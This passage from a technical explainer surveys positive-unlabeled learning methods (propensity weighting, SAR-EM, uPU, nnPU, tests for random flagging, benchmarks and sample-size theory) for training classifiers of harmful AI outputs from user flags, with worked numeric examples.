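Without a limit on w(x), the log no longer gives even a minimum for π, because all 400 flags might be mistakes. The effect of false flags also depends on which outputs get them. Suppose real harm is flagged at random and 40 of the 400 flags are false, all in type C, with the other 360 split evenly between types A and B. Type A then has 45% of the flags instead of 50%, and the largest share of harm consistent with the data rises from 2% to 2.2%. That error is tolerable, but corrections for biased flagging can make it much worse, because a false flag on an output with an assumed propensity of 1% counts as 100 harmful outputs.

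Some false flags are deliberate. Two people Zhang and colleagues interviewed described groups that filed false reports together to get accounts suspended. Another interviewee sometimes flagged posts at a friend's request "without even checking". Many flags like these can target the same output, so requiring several reports for each output doesn't reliably remove them.

Checking the flags is more reliable, and it takes little time if there are few of them. A specialist could read 400 flagged outputs in a few days and discard the ones flagged by mistake. The remaining flags would be correct but still biased, because rereading flagged outputs doesn't find harm that nobody flagged.

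### Known and estimated propensities

Sometimes the developer knows the propensity because it designed the review process. Suppose reviewers read a random 20% of the overt outputs and a random 4% of the ambiguous ones, and flag every harmful output they read. Their 200 flags in type A then represent 1,000 harmful outputs, and their 200 in type B represent 5,000. In general, a flag on an output with propensity e represents 1/e harmful outputs, of which 1/e − 1 are still unflagged.

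Bekker and colleagues turn this into a training rule. An unflagged output counts as one safe example. A flagged output counts as 1/e harmful examples and 1 − 1/e safe ones, which is negative whenever e is below 100%. In type B, each flag adds 25 harmful examples and removes 24 safe ones. The 200 flags therefore remove 4,800 safe examples, which cancels the 4,800 unflagged outputs that the rule initially counted as safe. If the propensities are correct, the average loss under this rule equals the loss the developer would measure with every true label, apart from sampling error.

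Bekker and colleagues show that training fails if the developer instead fills in each missing label with the classifier's own estimate and minimizes the expected loss. The developer is then scoring the classifier against its own estimates, so a classifier that calls every output harmful has an expected loss of zero.

The weighting rule's accuracy depends on the propensities it assumes. If the true propensity is e and the assumed one is ê, the rule miscounts a share 1 − e/ê of the harm. Assuming 20% for type B when the truth is 4% leaves 80% of its harm counted as safe. Assuming 2% makes the rule count 10,000 harmful outputs in type B, twice the true number. Errors in the propensity of an entirely safe type don't affect the count, because its outputs never receive correct flags for the rule to weight.

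If the propensities are unknown, the developer can try to learn them together with the classifier. This works only if flagging depends on some, but not all, of the features that determine harm. That may be realistic if reviewers couldn't see everything in the log. Suppose reviewers saw single conversations but not the rest of the account's history, and 250 outputs in type B went to accounts that had stated an intention to poison someone in another conversation. If 50 of the 250 were flagged, the propensity in type B is 20% and the type contains 1,000 harmful outputs. If only 10 were flagged, the propensity is 4% and all 5,000 outputs in the type are harmful.

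This example works because flagging is random within type B, so the developer can apply the methods for random flagging to each type separately. But each type needs its own purely harmful region and enough flags to measure. The approach would also fail if reviewers could see the stated intention, because they would probably flag those 250 outputs more often than other harmful outputs in type B.

Separate estimates also become impractical if many features affect flagging, because the number of groups multiplies. In *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, Bekker and Davis (2018) proposed SAR-EM, which fits one classifier and one propensity model to the whole log. It uses expectation-maximization, alternating between estimating hidden values and refitting the models to those estimates.

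1. Train a first classifier as if flagging were random, with the same propensity for every output.
2. For each unflagged output, calculate the chance that it is harmful anyway, r(1 − e)/(1 − r·e). If r and e are both 20%, as in type B in the 2% case, the result is 16.7%, which matches 800 missed outputs among 4,800.
3. Retrain the classifier with each unflagged output included twice, once as harmful with that chance as its weight and once as safe with the remaining weight.
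4. Retrain the propensity model to predict flags among the outputs that are probably harmful, using only the features that can affect flagging.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the propensities stop changing.

A serious weakness is that a propensity of 100% everywhere, meaning reviewers caught all the harm, also fits any log perfectly. Bekker and Davis steer the procedure away from this answer by shrinking the estimated propensities a little in every round, so that it attributes more harm to the unflagged outputs. Gerych and colleagues object that infinitely many other combinations fit equally well, so the method can return a propensity that is badly wrong. Their objection is decisive when any feature might affect flagging, but it is weaker when reviewers demonstrably lacked some of the features and each group has a purely harmful region, because the largest amount of harm that fits the log is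 then correct.

Gerych and colleagues identify the propensity without limiting how it varies. They assume that safe and harmful outputs never overlap, so the flagged share of a harmful type is its propensity. In the example, this gives 20% for type A and 4% for type B, and π is 6%. The method suits tasks such as deciding whether a photograph contains a dog, because the pixels determine the answer. It fails for the advice on drug doses, where it would count every answer to a nurse as harmful.

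### When clearer harm draws more flags

A developer who doesn't know the propensities may still believe that the most clearly harmful outputs are the most likely to be flagged. In 2019, Kato, Teshima and Honda built a method that assumes the more likely an output is to be harmful, the more likely it is to be flagged. Under this assumption, a classifier trained on flags ranks outputs correctly even though its probabilities are wrong. The developer then marks the highest-ranked outputs as harmful until the marked share equals π.

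In the example, the assumption implies that type A is at least as harmful as type B, and type B at least as harmful as type C. If π is 6%, the method marks all of types A and B. The order alone is compatible with every row of the first table, so the developer must get π from another source. Gerych and colleagues point out that such methods produce decisions but don't recover the propensity.

To recover it, they add the assumptions that some region is purely harmful and that the propensity follows a linear form. For example, if the propensity is proportional to the chance of harm and type A is wholly harmful, then type A's propensity is 20%, and elsewhere e(x) is 20% of r(x). The flagged share of type B is then 20% of r(x)². That share is 4%, so r(x) is about 45%, which gives 2,236 harmful outputs in type B and a π of about 3.2%. The log isn't enough to tell whether the proportionality holds,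 and other rules that preserve the order would give different answers.

The order itself does not hold if people conceal the worst harm most carefully. A crude insult may attract more flags than a fluent message that persuades an old man to hand over his savings. Enock and colleagues found a smaller violation of the rule, in which equally abusive comments drew different numbers of flags depending on whom they attacked.

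In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) use a new assumption about flagging that they show to be more general than several common ones. They combine it with results from robust statistics, the study of estimates that withstand contaminated data, and report better predictions and shorter running times than the leading alternatives. Their method could spare a developer the difficult step of estimating a propensity for every output. But changing the threshold doesn't change how outputs are ranked, so if a type of harm that is never flagged scores as low as the safe outputs around it, a threshold low enough to catch the harm will also catch those safe outputs.

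### New harm among familiar safe outputs

Flags also become unrepresentative when the harm changes. Last month's flags may cover weapon instructions, while this month's harmful outputs involve a new kind of scam. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2020), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift*, showed that learning is possible even if the old and new harm have nothing in common, as long as the safe outputs keep the same distribution. The developer needs a pool of unlabeled outputs from each month and must know or estimate the harmful share of each.

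Hammoudeh and Lowd's two-step method first uses the old flags and the old pool to estimate each old output's chance of being safe. The old pool, weighted by these chances, then serves as a sample of safe outputs. The second step compares this sample with the new pool and treats as harmful whatever the safe outputs can't account for. If the new pool contains 3,000 outputs of a type that never occurred among last month's safe ones, the method can identify them as harmful even if none of them is flagged. Hammoudeh and Lowd also combine both steps in one formula, but in most of their main experiments one of the two-step versions did better.

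Of the approaches here, only this one can find harm of a type nobody has flagged, and only if that harm is new. If reviewers overlooked bad medical advice in both months, the first step would count it as safe and the second would confirm the mistake. The method also assumes that last month's flags were representative of last month's harm. If they were not, the developer must first correct that bias with one of the other methods.

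Safe outputs change too. A company might release a tool for drafting legal letters, and 3,000 harmless letters would look just like a new kind of harm. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested a similar case with spam filters, using spam from 2005 as the labeled examples and email from 2007 as the target. The legitimate messages came mostly from employees of the energy company Enron in the 2005 collection and from a university in the 2007 collection. Their methods misclassified 25% to 33% of the 2007 messages, compared with about 41% for a method that assumed random flagging and 0.6% for a classifier trained on labeled email from 2007.

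### What it costs to assume random flagging

Hammoudeh and Lowd's other experiments show that a standard method can become much less accurate when its flags are not representative. One experiment treated odd handwritten digits as "harmful" and even ones as safe. A method that assumed random flagging misclassified 5.5% of test images when the labeled examples included all five odd digits, but 35.1% when they included only sevens and nines. The table gives the percentage of test items that each method misclassified.

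| Task | Method | Labels cover all kinds | Labels cover some kinds | Labels cover other kinds only |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Handwritten digits | Assumes random flagging | 5.5 | 35.1 | 30.9 |
| | Two-step | 11.6 | 8.3 | 3.1 |
| Newsgroup posts | Assumes random flagging | 14.1 | 28.8 | 35.3 |
| | Two-step | 16.7 | 15.1 | 5.6 |
| Photographs | Assumes random flagging | 12.3 | 27.4 | 47.5 |
| | Two-step | 15.5 | 15.1 | 11.2 |

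The last column uses different and easier pairs of classes, so its figures can be compared only with each other. At 47.5%, the standard method did little better than random guessing. These are severe forms of bias, in which some kinds of positive example never get a label. They resemble a log in which reviewers catch overt harm and miss everything else, but the results don't show how much a milder bias, like the one Enock and colleagues measured, would hurt performance.

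The two-step method did worse in the first column, where the labels were representative. Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk (2024) found a similar trade-off in *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, using seven datasets where flagging was random. A method designed for biased flags took roughly 3 to 14 times as long to train as one that assumes random flagging. Its accuracy was 71.8% instead of 81.0% on one set of photographs, although it was slightly better on two other datasets. Wrongly assuming that flagging is random usually does more damage than wrongly assuming it is biased, because methods for biased flags still work when flagging is random, though less efficiently.

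### Testing for random flagging

Teisseyre and colleagues devised a statistical test to help a developer choose between the two kinds of method. If flagging is random, the flagged outputs should resemble the harmful outputs as a whole. The full set of harmful outputs is unknown, so the test uses a stand-in for it.

1. Train a classifier to separate flagged from unflagged outputs.
2. Take all the flagged outputs and add the highest-scoring unflagged ones until the set is as large as π implies.
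3. Draw random flags within this set several hundred times, and each time measure how far the chosen outputs differ from the whole set.
4. Reject random flagging if the real flags differ from the set more than nearly all of the random ones do.

The researchers compared four measures of difference and recommend the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which compares distributions one feature at a time and adds up the gaps. It kept false alarms within a 5% limit on all seven real datasets, but its ability to detect bias varied widely. When the chance of a label depended moderately on a single feature, it detected the bias in 24% of trials on one dataset and 100% on another.

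In a second set of trials, the examples that most clearly belonged to the positive class were the most likely to be labeled, much as overt harm might attract more flags. When this bias was moderate, the test detected it in 95% of trials on a breast cancer dataset but in only 6% on a dataset of image segments, barely above the rate of false alarms. A stronger bias raised the detection rate on the image segments to 30%. Finding no bias is therefore weak evidence that there is none, unless the developer has reason to think the test would have detected bias in data like theirs.

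The test also needs π, and its result can depend entirely on the value supplied. If the developer enters 2%, the stand-in set contains 1,000 outputs from type A and 1,000 from type B. Random flags would split evenly between the types, as the real flags do, so the test does not reject random flagging. If the developer enters 6%, the set contains 1,000 outputs from type A and 5,000 from type B. Random flags would then put about 67 in type A and 333 in type B, but the real split is 200 and 200, so the test clearly rejects random flagging. Estimating π by assuming random flagging would give 2%, but then the test would rely on the assumption it is meant to check. No other test could do better with the log alone, because the log is identical in both cases.

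Teisseyre and colleagues found that overestimating π often causes false alarms, because safe outputs then enter the stand-in set. Most estimators tend to overestimate π when no region contains only harmful outputs.

Harm that nobody flags also makes the test unreliable. Suppose the log matches the 2% case except that another 1,000 outputs in type C are harmful and have a propensity of zero. Type C has the lowest scores, so none of it enters the stand-in set. With π set to 2%, the test again does not reject random flagging. With π set to the true value of 3%, it does, but the stand-in set now contains 2,000 outputs from type B. The developer would conclude that reviewers were overlooking ambiguous harm.

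## Training a classifier from flags and unlabeled outputs

Most PU classifiers assume random flagging and need a value for either π, the share of outputs that are harmful, or c, the share of harmful outputs that reviewers flag. With either value, a developer can correct an ordinary classifier after training or build the correction into training.

### Dividing by the label frequency

Elkan and Noto corrected the classifier after training. An output with features x carries a flag only if it is harmful and someone flags it, so

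P(flagged | x) = P(harmful | x) · P(flagged | harmful, x).

Under random flagging the last factor is c for every x. Dividing by it gives

P(harmful | x) = P(flagged | x) / c.

In the 100,000-output example, c is 0.2. A classifier that predicts flags perfectly gives the overt outputs (type A) a score of 0.2 and the ambiguous ones (type B) a score of 0.04. Dividing these scores by c gives 1 and 0.2, the true chances of harm. A developer who only wants to block outputs that are more likely harmful than not could instead keep the scores and lower the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1, which is half of c.

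Elkan and Noto's preferred estimate of c, the average score of the flagged outputs, is 12% in the example and would raise type A's score to 1.67, which can't be a probability. They also considered using the highest score of any output, which is exactly 20% here because type A is wholly harmful. They advised against it because an estimate based on a single output varies a lot between samples. Averaging the scores within a region known to be purely harmful would avoid both problems.

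Dividing by c also magnifies errors. With c at 20%, it multiplies any error in the predicted chance of a flag by five. If the classifier gave type B a score of 11% instead of 4%, the filter would block all 5,000 ambiguous outputs. Elkan and Noto warn that several common classifiers, including decision trees and support vector machines, produce scores that are not accurate probabilities. They recommend fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities before dividing. They tried this on 2,453 records of proteins known to be involved in signaling across cell membranes and 4,906 unlabeled records, 348 of which were also of such proteins. Both the division and a related method, which counts each unlabeled record as partly positive and partly negative, did better than the best earlier approach.

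A large neural network may memorize which training outputs carry flags and score those near 1 and similar unflagged outputs near 0. No such curve can fix this problem, and dividing the scores by c does not identify the harmful outputs among the unflagged ones.

### Estimating the loss on safe outputs

Unbiased PU learning (uPU) changes the quantity that training minimizes. With complete labels, a classifier would minimize its risk, which is its average loss over all outputs:

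risk = π · (loss on harmful outputs) + (1 − π) · (loss on safe outputs).

If the loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct decision, the risk is the share of outputs that the classifier gets wrong. The flagged set is a sample of harmful outputs, so the developer can use it to estimate the average loss on harmful outputs. Without a sample of safe outputs, the developer has no direct way to estimate the average loss on those.

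However, the developer can score the classifier on the pool as if every output in it were safe. The result mixes the loss on safe outputs, which the developer wants, with a loss on harmful outputs scored by the wrong standard:

pool loss = (1 − π) · (loss on safe outputs) + π · (loss on harmful outputs scored as safe).

The flagged set supplies an estimate of the last term. Subtracting it leaves the missing part of the risk:

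(1 − π) · (loss on safe outputs) = pool loss − π · (loss on flagged outputs scored as safe).

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama developed this approach in 2014 and 2015. For a classifier chosen in advance, the estimate equals the true risk on average. If the data come from a single log and copies of the flagged outputs stay in the pool, the method is the same as the weighting rule for known propensities, with the same propensity for every output. Each of the 400 flags adds five harmful examples and cancels five safe ones. The same subtraction works on the loss of a model that generates outputs.

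The table applies the formula to three possible filters. The harmful-class term is π times the share of flags the filter misses. The safe-class term is the share of the pool it blocks minus π times the share of flags it blocks.

| Assumed π | Filter blocks | Harmful-class term | Safe-class term | Estimated risk |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | Nothing | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2% | A | 0.01 | 0.01 − 0.01 = 0 | 0.01 |
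| 2% | A and B | 0 | 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 6% | Nothing | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 6% | A | 0.03 | 0.01 − 0.03 = −0.02 | 0.01 |
| 6% | A and B | 0 | 0.06 − 0.06 = 0 | 0 |

With π correctly set to 2%, all three estimates are right. Blocking only type A misses 1,000 harmful outputs, or 1% of the log. Blocking both types catches them but also blocks 4,000 safe outputs, or 4% of the log. The formula identifies the better filter without any outputs labeled safe.

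With π wrongly set to 6%, the formula gives its lowest error estimate, zero mistakes, to blocking both types. Half of the flags are in type A, so a π of 6% implies 3,000 harmful outputs in a type that has only 1,000 outputs. The formula therefore estimates that the first filter blocks −2,000 safe outputs. In a large sample, a clearly negative safe-class term for a filter chosen in advance is a sign that π is too high or that flagging is not random.

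### How a network exploits the subtraction

The safe-class term can also turn negative when π is correct. Suppose a network memorizes the 400 flagged outputs and blocks only those. It blocks 100% of the flags, so its harmful-class term is zero. It also blocks 0.4% of the pool, so its safe-class term is 0.004 − 0.02 = −0.016. That is far better than the 0.01 of the filter that blocks type A, but the network would not block any new outputs, including harmful ones.

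The losses that developers use in training strengthen this incentive. Some have no upper limit, so the network can keep lowering its estimated risk by becoming more certain about the flagged outputs. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. Under uPU, the network's estimated risk on the training data fell below zero, while its risk on test data stopped improving and ended higher than that of a network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. A linear model did not show the problem.

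Their remedy, non-negative PU learning (nnPU), uses the fact that a true loss can't be negative. It replaces the safe-class term with zero whenever the term falls below zero. Training works on small batches of data:

1. Calculate the safe-class term for the batch.
2. If it is zero or higher, update the network as uPU would.
3. If it is negative, update the network in the direction that raises the term.

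A developer can tolerate slightly negative values in step 2, since chance affects small batches. The developer can also make the updates in step 3 smaller. In the digit experiment, nnPU ended with the lowest test risk of the three methods. Further tests compared nnPU with ordinary training on four datasets, each with 1,000 labeled positives. Ordinary training used the same positives and about 250 to 560 labeled negatives. nnPU did better on three datasets and about equally well on the fourth, a collection of newsgroup posts.

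Hammoudeh and Lowd proposed a simpler correction that uses the absolute value of the safe-class term. A term of −0.016 counts as a loss of 0.016, so ordinary training pushes it back toward zero without a separate rule for negative batches. In their comparison on 14 datasets, this variant had lower error than nnPU on eight, higher error on four, and the same error on two. No difference exceeded half a percentage point, and the training settings had been chosen to suit nnPU.

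Neither correction rules out memorization. In the example, the memorizing network has a risk of zero under nnPU, still below the better filter's 0.01. Its risk is 0.016 under the absolute-value variant, but a network that also blocked 1,600 arbitrary outputs from the pool would have a risk of zero. The corrections help because they remove the reward for pushing the safe-class term below zero, and a network may learn the broad patterns before it reaches that point. Kiryo and colleagues' error guarantees also require some limit on how flexible the network is.

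Both corrections also add bias, because they sometimes raise an estimate and never lower it. For a fixed classifier that makes some mistakes on safe outputs, Kiryo and colleagues proved that the bias of nnPU shrinks exponentially as the samples grow. This result doesn't cover the filter that blocks only type A, which makes no such mistakes. The filter's true safe-class term is zero, so its estimate falls below zero about half the time by chance. Even so, with 400 separately collected flags and a pool of 100,000, nnPU would overstate the filter's 1% risk by only about 0.02 percentage points on average, and the absolute-value variant by about 0.05.

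### How accurate π needs to be

A classifier can tolerate a fairly large error in π if the error doesn't move any type of output across the cut-off. In the example, uPU blocks only type A for any assumed π between 1% and 5%. Below 1% it blocks nothing, and above 5% it blocks type B as well.

The corrected methods tolerate less overestimation of π than uPU does. With unlimited data, nnPU starts to block type B when the assumed π passes 4%, and the absolute-value variant does so at 3.5%. When the assumed π is above 2%, a filter that blocks only type A has a negative safe-class term. This term lowers the filter's estimated risk under uPU, is set to zero under nnPU, and raises the estimated risk under the absolute-value variant. The corrections that protect against memorization therefore make overblocking more likely when π is overestimated, and estimates of π usually err in that direction.

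These ranges also depend on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing a harmful output were three times as bad as blocking a safe one, the filter should block anything with at least a 25% chance of harm. It should still allow type B, which has a 20% chance of harm, but uPU would block type B if the assumed π were even slightly above 2.5%.

Kiryo and colleagues tested nnPU with values of π up to 20% too low or too high. On handwritten digits, any error made the results worse, and understating π did more damage than overstating it. On the other three datasets, the best results came from values 10% or 20% too high. They attribute this to the safe-class term reaching zero sooner when π is higher, which leaves the network less room to memorize. But the positive class made up 40% to 50% of each dataset. When harm is rare, a few safe outputs in a supposedly pure region can double the estimate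 of π, and these tests don't cover errors of that size.

*Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) notes that the estimated safe-class term can fall far below zero, and aims to design a non-negative estimator for data in which positives are rare and hard to tell from negatives. Ambiguous harmful outputs, such as the drug-dose advice, are both rare and hard to tell from safe ones.

### Choosing reliable safe examples

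Another family of methods looks for unlabeled outputs that are almost certainly safe, then trains an ordinary classifier on these and the flagged outputs. In the example, type C has no flags, so the developer could use its 94,000 outputs as safe examples. But if the developer leaves type B out of the safe examples, the only type B outputs in training are the 200 flagged ones, and the classifier learns to treat all ambiguous outputs as harmful.

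A better procedure removes only as many outputs from the pool as π implies. With π at 2%, it would drop the 1,000 outputs of type A and 1,000 of type B, leaving 4,000 ambiguous outputs as safe examples. If the flagged set then receives 2% of the total training weight, the classifier assigns type B the correct 20% chance of harm. The procedure works only if π is known, so it avoids the subtraction in uPU but still needs an estimate of π.

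### Matching the predicted share of harm

Dist-PU (Zhao et al., 2022) trains the classifier so that its predicted share of positives matches the true share, which is π in the pool and 100% in the flagged set. A score of 1 for type A and 0.2 for type B meets the condition for the pool, since it predicts the correct total of 2,000 harmful outputs. But it doesn't meet the condition for the flagged set, because half of the flagged outputs are type B and would also need a score of 1. A classifier can meet both conditions only if the features separate harmful outputs from safe ones.

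In *ALM-PU*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce the dependence on π by minimizing the loss on a reliably labeled set while keeping the loss on the unlabeled set within a limit. They report an average improvement of 2% over earlier methods.

### Learning better representations

Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that the main obstacle is how the network represents the data internally. If its representations of harmful and safe examples overlap, even a good estimate of the risk won't separate them. Their method, NcPU, doesn't need π or any examples labeled negative.

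NcPU pulls together the representations of pairs of examples that the classifier currently places in the same class. Some of these pairs actually belong to different classes, and under the usual loss they have the most influence, because the pull is strongest between points that are far apart. Zhao and colleagues changed the loss so that pairs that are already similar have more influence. The method then gives each unlabeled example the label of the nearer class center. A separate rule labels an example negative when the classifier is confident that it is, but the method can reverse that label later. In one test without this rule, the classifier caught 98.7% of the positives, but only 67% of the examples it labeled positive were actually positive.

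The experiments used 1,000 labeled positives for the two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 500 for a set of satellite images of buildings after disasters. The table gives accuracy for the photographs and the F1 score for the buildings. F1 combines the share of damaged buildings that were found with the share of buildings reported as damaged that were damaged.

| Method | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, accuracy | Damaged buildings, F1 |
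|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Treat unlabeled as negative | 60.5% | 50.4% | 25.7% |
| uPU | 65.5% | 61.4% | 55.4% |
| nnPU | 87.3% | 72.0% | 59.7% |
| Dist-PU | 85.3% | 67.6% | 57.6% |
| NcPU | 97.4% | 88.3% | 64.8% |
| Full labels | 97.0% | 89.7% | 73.3% |

On CIFAR-10, NcPU slightly outperformed a classifier trained with full labels. Much of the gain comes from the new loss. When Zhao and colleagues added it to plain uPU and supplied the true π, accuracy rose from 69.4% to 97.4%, even though nothing stopped the safe-class term from turning negative. Using the new loss with full labels raised accuracy further, to 98.8%.

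In the same experiments, nnPU did better on CIFAR-10 with an estimated π (87.3%) than with the true one (83.3%). If the estimate was too high, this fits Kiryo and colleagues' explanation that overstating π limits memorization. The result also means that a developer can't judge an estimate of π by how well the resulting classifier performs.

All of these tests used images, and the picture itself largely determined the class. Better representations could help a classifier separate weapon instructions from a recipe, but not a harmless reply to a nurse from a harmful reply to a poisoner when the two replies are identical.

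### Choosing a model without safe labels

Every method has settings to choose, such as how fast to update the network and when to stop training. Bekker and Davis noted that researchers usually evaluate PU classifiers on fully labeled test data, even though PU learning is meant for cases where full labels aren't available. In a benchmark published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, Wang and colleagues compared 17 methods on four datasets, choosing settings by two criteria that need only held-out positives and unlabeled data.

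Their first criterion is proxy accuracy:

2π · (share of flagged outputs caught) + (share of pool outputs let through).

On average, this equals the true accuracy plus π. The filter that blocks only type A scores 0.02 + 0.99 = 1.01, an accuracy of 99%. The filter that blocks both types scores 0.98, an accuracy of 96%. The formula is the uPU risk rewritten so that higher is better, and it is applied to outputs the network hasn't seen, so memorizing the training flags doesn't raise the score. The score does depend on π. With π set to 6%, blocking both types would score higher than blocking only type A, 1.06 to 1.05.

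The second criterion, proxy AUC, measures ranking as the chance that a random flagged output scores higher than a random output from the pool, with ties counting half. The true AUC compares harmful outputs with safe ones. Harmful outputs in the pool lower the proxy, but in the same way for every classifier, so a higher proxy means a higher true AUC on average. A developer can therefore compare rankings without knowing π. Both criteria assume that the flagged outputs represent harmful outputs in general.

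A classifier can rank outputs well and still have a poor cut-off. On a CIFAR-10 task, a method called VPU reached 84.9% accuracy with settings chosen by proxy accuracy, but only 65.7% with settings chosen by proxy AUC, even though the latter gave a slightly better ranking. Proxy AUC suits a developer who wants to rank outputs for reviewers, while proxy accuracy suits one who wants a filter.

Most methods lost little accuracy without labeled validation data. On the same CIFAR-10 task, nnPU lost less than half a percentage point when proxy accuracy replaced true accuracy as the criterion. Holistic-PU looked competitive with nnPU under true accuracy, at 81.8%, but fell to 50.2% under proxy accuracy, no better than guessing.

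### Which methods held up

Wang and colleagues also tested their correction for leftover pools, which adds copies of the labeled positives back to the pool. Without it, methods such as uPU and nnPU became less accurate as more positives were labeled, because labeling a positive removed it from the pool. The table shows accuracy on one task from each dataset, with settings chosen by proxy accuracy.

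| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette photographs | Letters | Digits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| uPU | 80.2% | 71.1% | 75.0% | 83.1% |
| uPU, corrected pool | 85.9% | 75.0% | 92.2% | 93.4% |
| nnPU | 82.0% | 75.6% | 85.1% | 90.6% |
| nnPU, corrected pool | 85.5% | 76.5% | 91.9% | 92.6% |
| Dist-PU | 81.6% | 70.4% | 77.1% | 87.7% |
| Dist-PU, corrected pool | 87.1% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 92.0% |
| P3MIX-C | 86.4% | 78.8% | 80.0% | 92.7% |
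| PUbN | 86.5% | 75.7% | 88.9% | 93.8% |

With the correction, uPU's accuracy on letters rose by 17 percentage points, the highest of all 17 methods on that task. A different method was most accurate on each of the other three tasks. Wang and colleagues conclude that no method is best in every case and that some early, simple ones already do well. They also describe the correction as a consistent improvement, but Dist-PU became less accurate on several tasks, falling by more than nine points on letters.

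uPU did about as well as nnPU once the pool was right, which is surprising given how badly it overfitted in the other experiments. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues checked each network every 100 training steps and kept the version with the best score on held-out data. A developer who does the same could stop before memorization does much damage. Trying uPU and nnPU with a correct pool and held-out flags therefore seems a better first step than adopting the newest method.

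The benchmark provides little evidence about rare harm. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that its datasets are small, and in the image tasks half of the classes counted as positive. If 2% of outputs were harmful, a filter that blocks nothing would be 98% accurate, so the differences in accuracy between useful filters would be much smaller and harder to measure. None of the four datasets contains text written by a language model.

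### Safety classifiers with a few labels of both kinds

Evidence on language-model safety comes from an easier problem, in which some harmless examples are labeled too. Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts and harmful responses. They used 200 or 2,000 labeled examples, half harmful and half harmless, and treated the rest of the training data as unlabeled. The full training sets contained about 77,000 prompts and 34,000 prompt-response pairs.

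FixMatch, the simplest of the three methods, trains the classifier on its own labels for unlabeled texts. When the classifier is confident enough in a label, it learns to give the same label to a reworded version of the text. MarginMatch also requires the label to have been stable over earlier rounds of training. MultiMatch uses three classifiers that share one network, and it can learn from a label even when they disagree, as long as one of them is confident enough.

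The rewording mattered. Translating a text into another language and back sometimes changed its meaning and sometimes barely changed the text. Dinută and colleagues instead asked language models without safety restrictions to replace the harmful phrases while keeping the intent. The table gives F1 scores for harmful content. The scores with unlabeled data are for the best combination of method and rewording.

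| Task | Labels | Labels only | With unlabeled data | All labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompts | 200 | 74.8% | 79.5% | 87.0% |
| Prompts | 2,000 | 82.8% | 85.6% | 87.0% |
| Responses | 200 | 58.6% | 61.1% | 72.1% |
| Responses | 2,000 | 68.9% | 70.9% | 72.1% |

With 2,000 labels and the unlabeled data, the classifier scored within 1.4 points of one trained on every label, but most of the improvement came from the labels. Going from 200 to 2,000 labels raised the score by 8 points for prompts and 10 for responses, while adding unlabeled data raised it by 2 to 5. Unlabeled data helped least with responses, the task closest to checking a model's outputs.

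The benefit was also less reliable on data from other sources. On a set of prompts from OpenAI, classifiers with 2,000 labels scored 65.9% without the unlabeled data and between 57.9% and 63.0% with it. Dinută and colleagues suggest that their classifier was too small to generalize well and that the unlabeled data, which came from the same collection as the labels, was not diverse enough. A company's own log would at least match the outputs it wants to check now, but future outputs might differ.

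A developer who has only flags can't apply these methods unchanged, because a classifier trained only on harmful labels could label everything harmful with high confidence. The developer could ask a reliable judge to confirm some safe outputs. In a pool with 2% harm, finding 400 safe outputs would take about 408 random checks. But about 384 of the 400 would be ordinary-looking outputs of type C, and only about 16 would be type B, where safe examples are most needed.

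## How many flagged and unlabeled examples are needed

A developer with enough flagged outputs and a large enough pool of unlabeled ones may not need confirmed safe outputs. Learning theory provides estimates of how many of each are needed, assuming that the developer picks a filter from a fixed set of candidates, each of which marks every output as harmful or safe.

The number of examples needed depends on how good the chosen rule has to be. The error tolerance ε is how far its error rate may exceed that of the best candidate rule, and δ is the allowed chance that an unlucky sample leads to a rule outside that tolerance. The number also depends on how varied the candidates are, usually measured by the VC dimension, d, the size of the largest set of outputs that the candidates can label in every possible way. Cut-offs on a single severity score have a VC dimension of 1, and rules that add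 up n weighted features and apply a cut-off have a VC dimension of n + 1. Reducing δ takes few extra examples, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. The bounds below leave out logarithms and constant factors.

The number of examples needed depends heavily on whether some candidate filter makes no mistakes. In the 100,000-output example, none does, because type B mixes harmful and safe outputs. The best filter blocks only type A and errs on 1% of outputs. A perfect filter might exist if the features separated the nurse from the poisoner.

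### Why flags alone rarely suffice

If a cut-off on a single severity score perfectly separates harmful behavior from safe behavior, randomly drawn flagged examples are enough. The developer sets the cut-off at the lowest score among them, which blocks no safe behavior and, given enough flagged examples, misses little harmful behavior.

In 1987 Natarajan worked out which sets of rules a learner can learn from positive examples alone. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) recount in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* that almost no interesting set qualifies, not even the rules that use a straight line to separate examples described by two features.

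For example, suppose that each output has two scores, which place it at one of thousands of points around a circle. A straight line can separate any one of these points from the rest. One point holds a tenth of all outputs, all of them safe, and every other output is harmful. None of the developer's 400 flagged outputs falls on the safe point, but they also miss most of the harmful points, so the developer can't tell from the flags which point is safe. A pool of unlabeled outputs makes the safe point easy to identify, because about a tenth of the pool falls there.

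Mansouri and Ben-David (2025) generalized this argument in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*. Their "claw number" is the largest k for which there are sets of every size where the rules can cut off any k points from the rest. If k is at least 1, as it is for straight lines, flags alone are not enough, and the developer needs a pool of at least about k/ε unlabeled examples.

### When some rule is perfect

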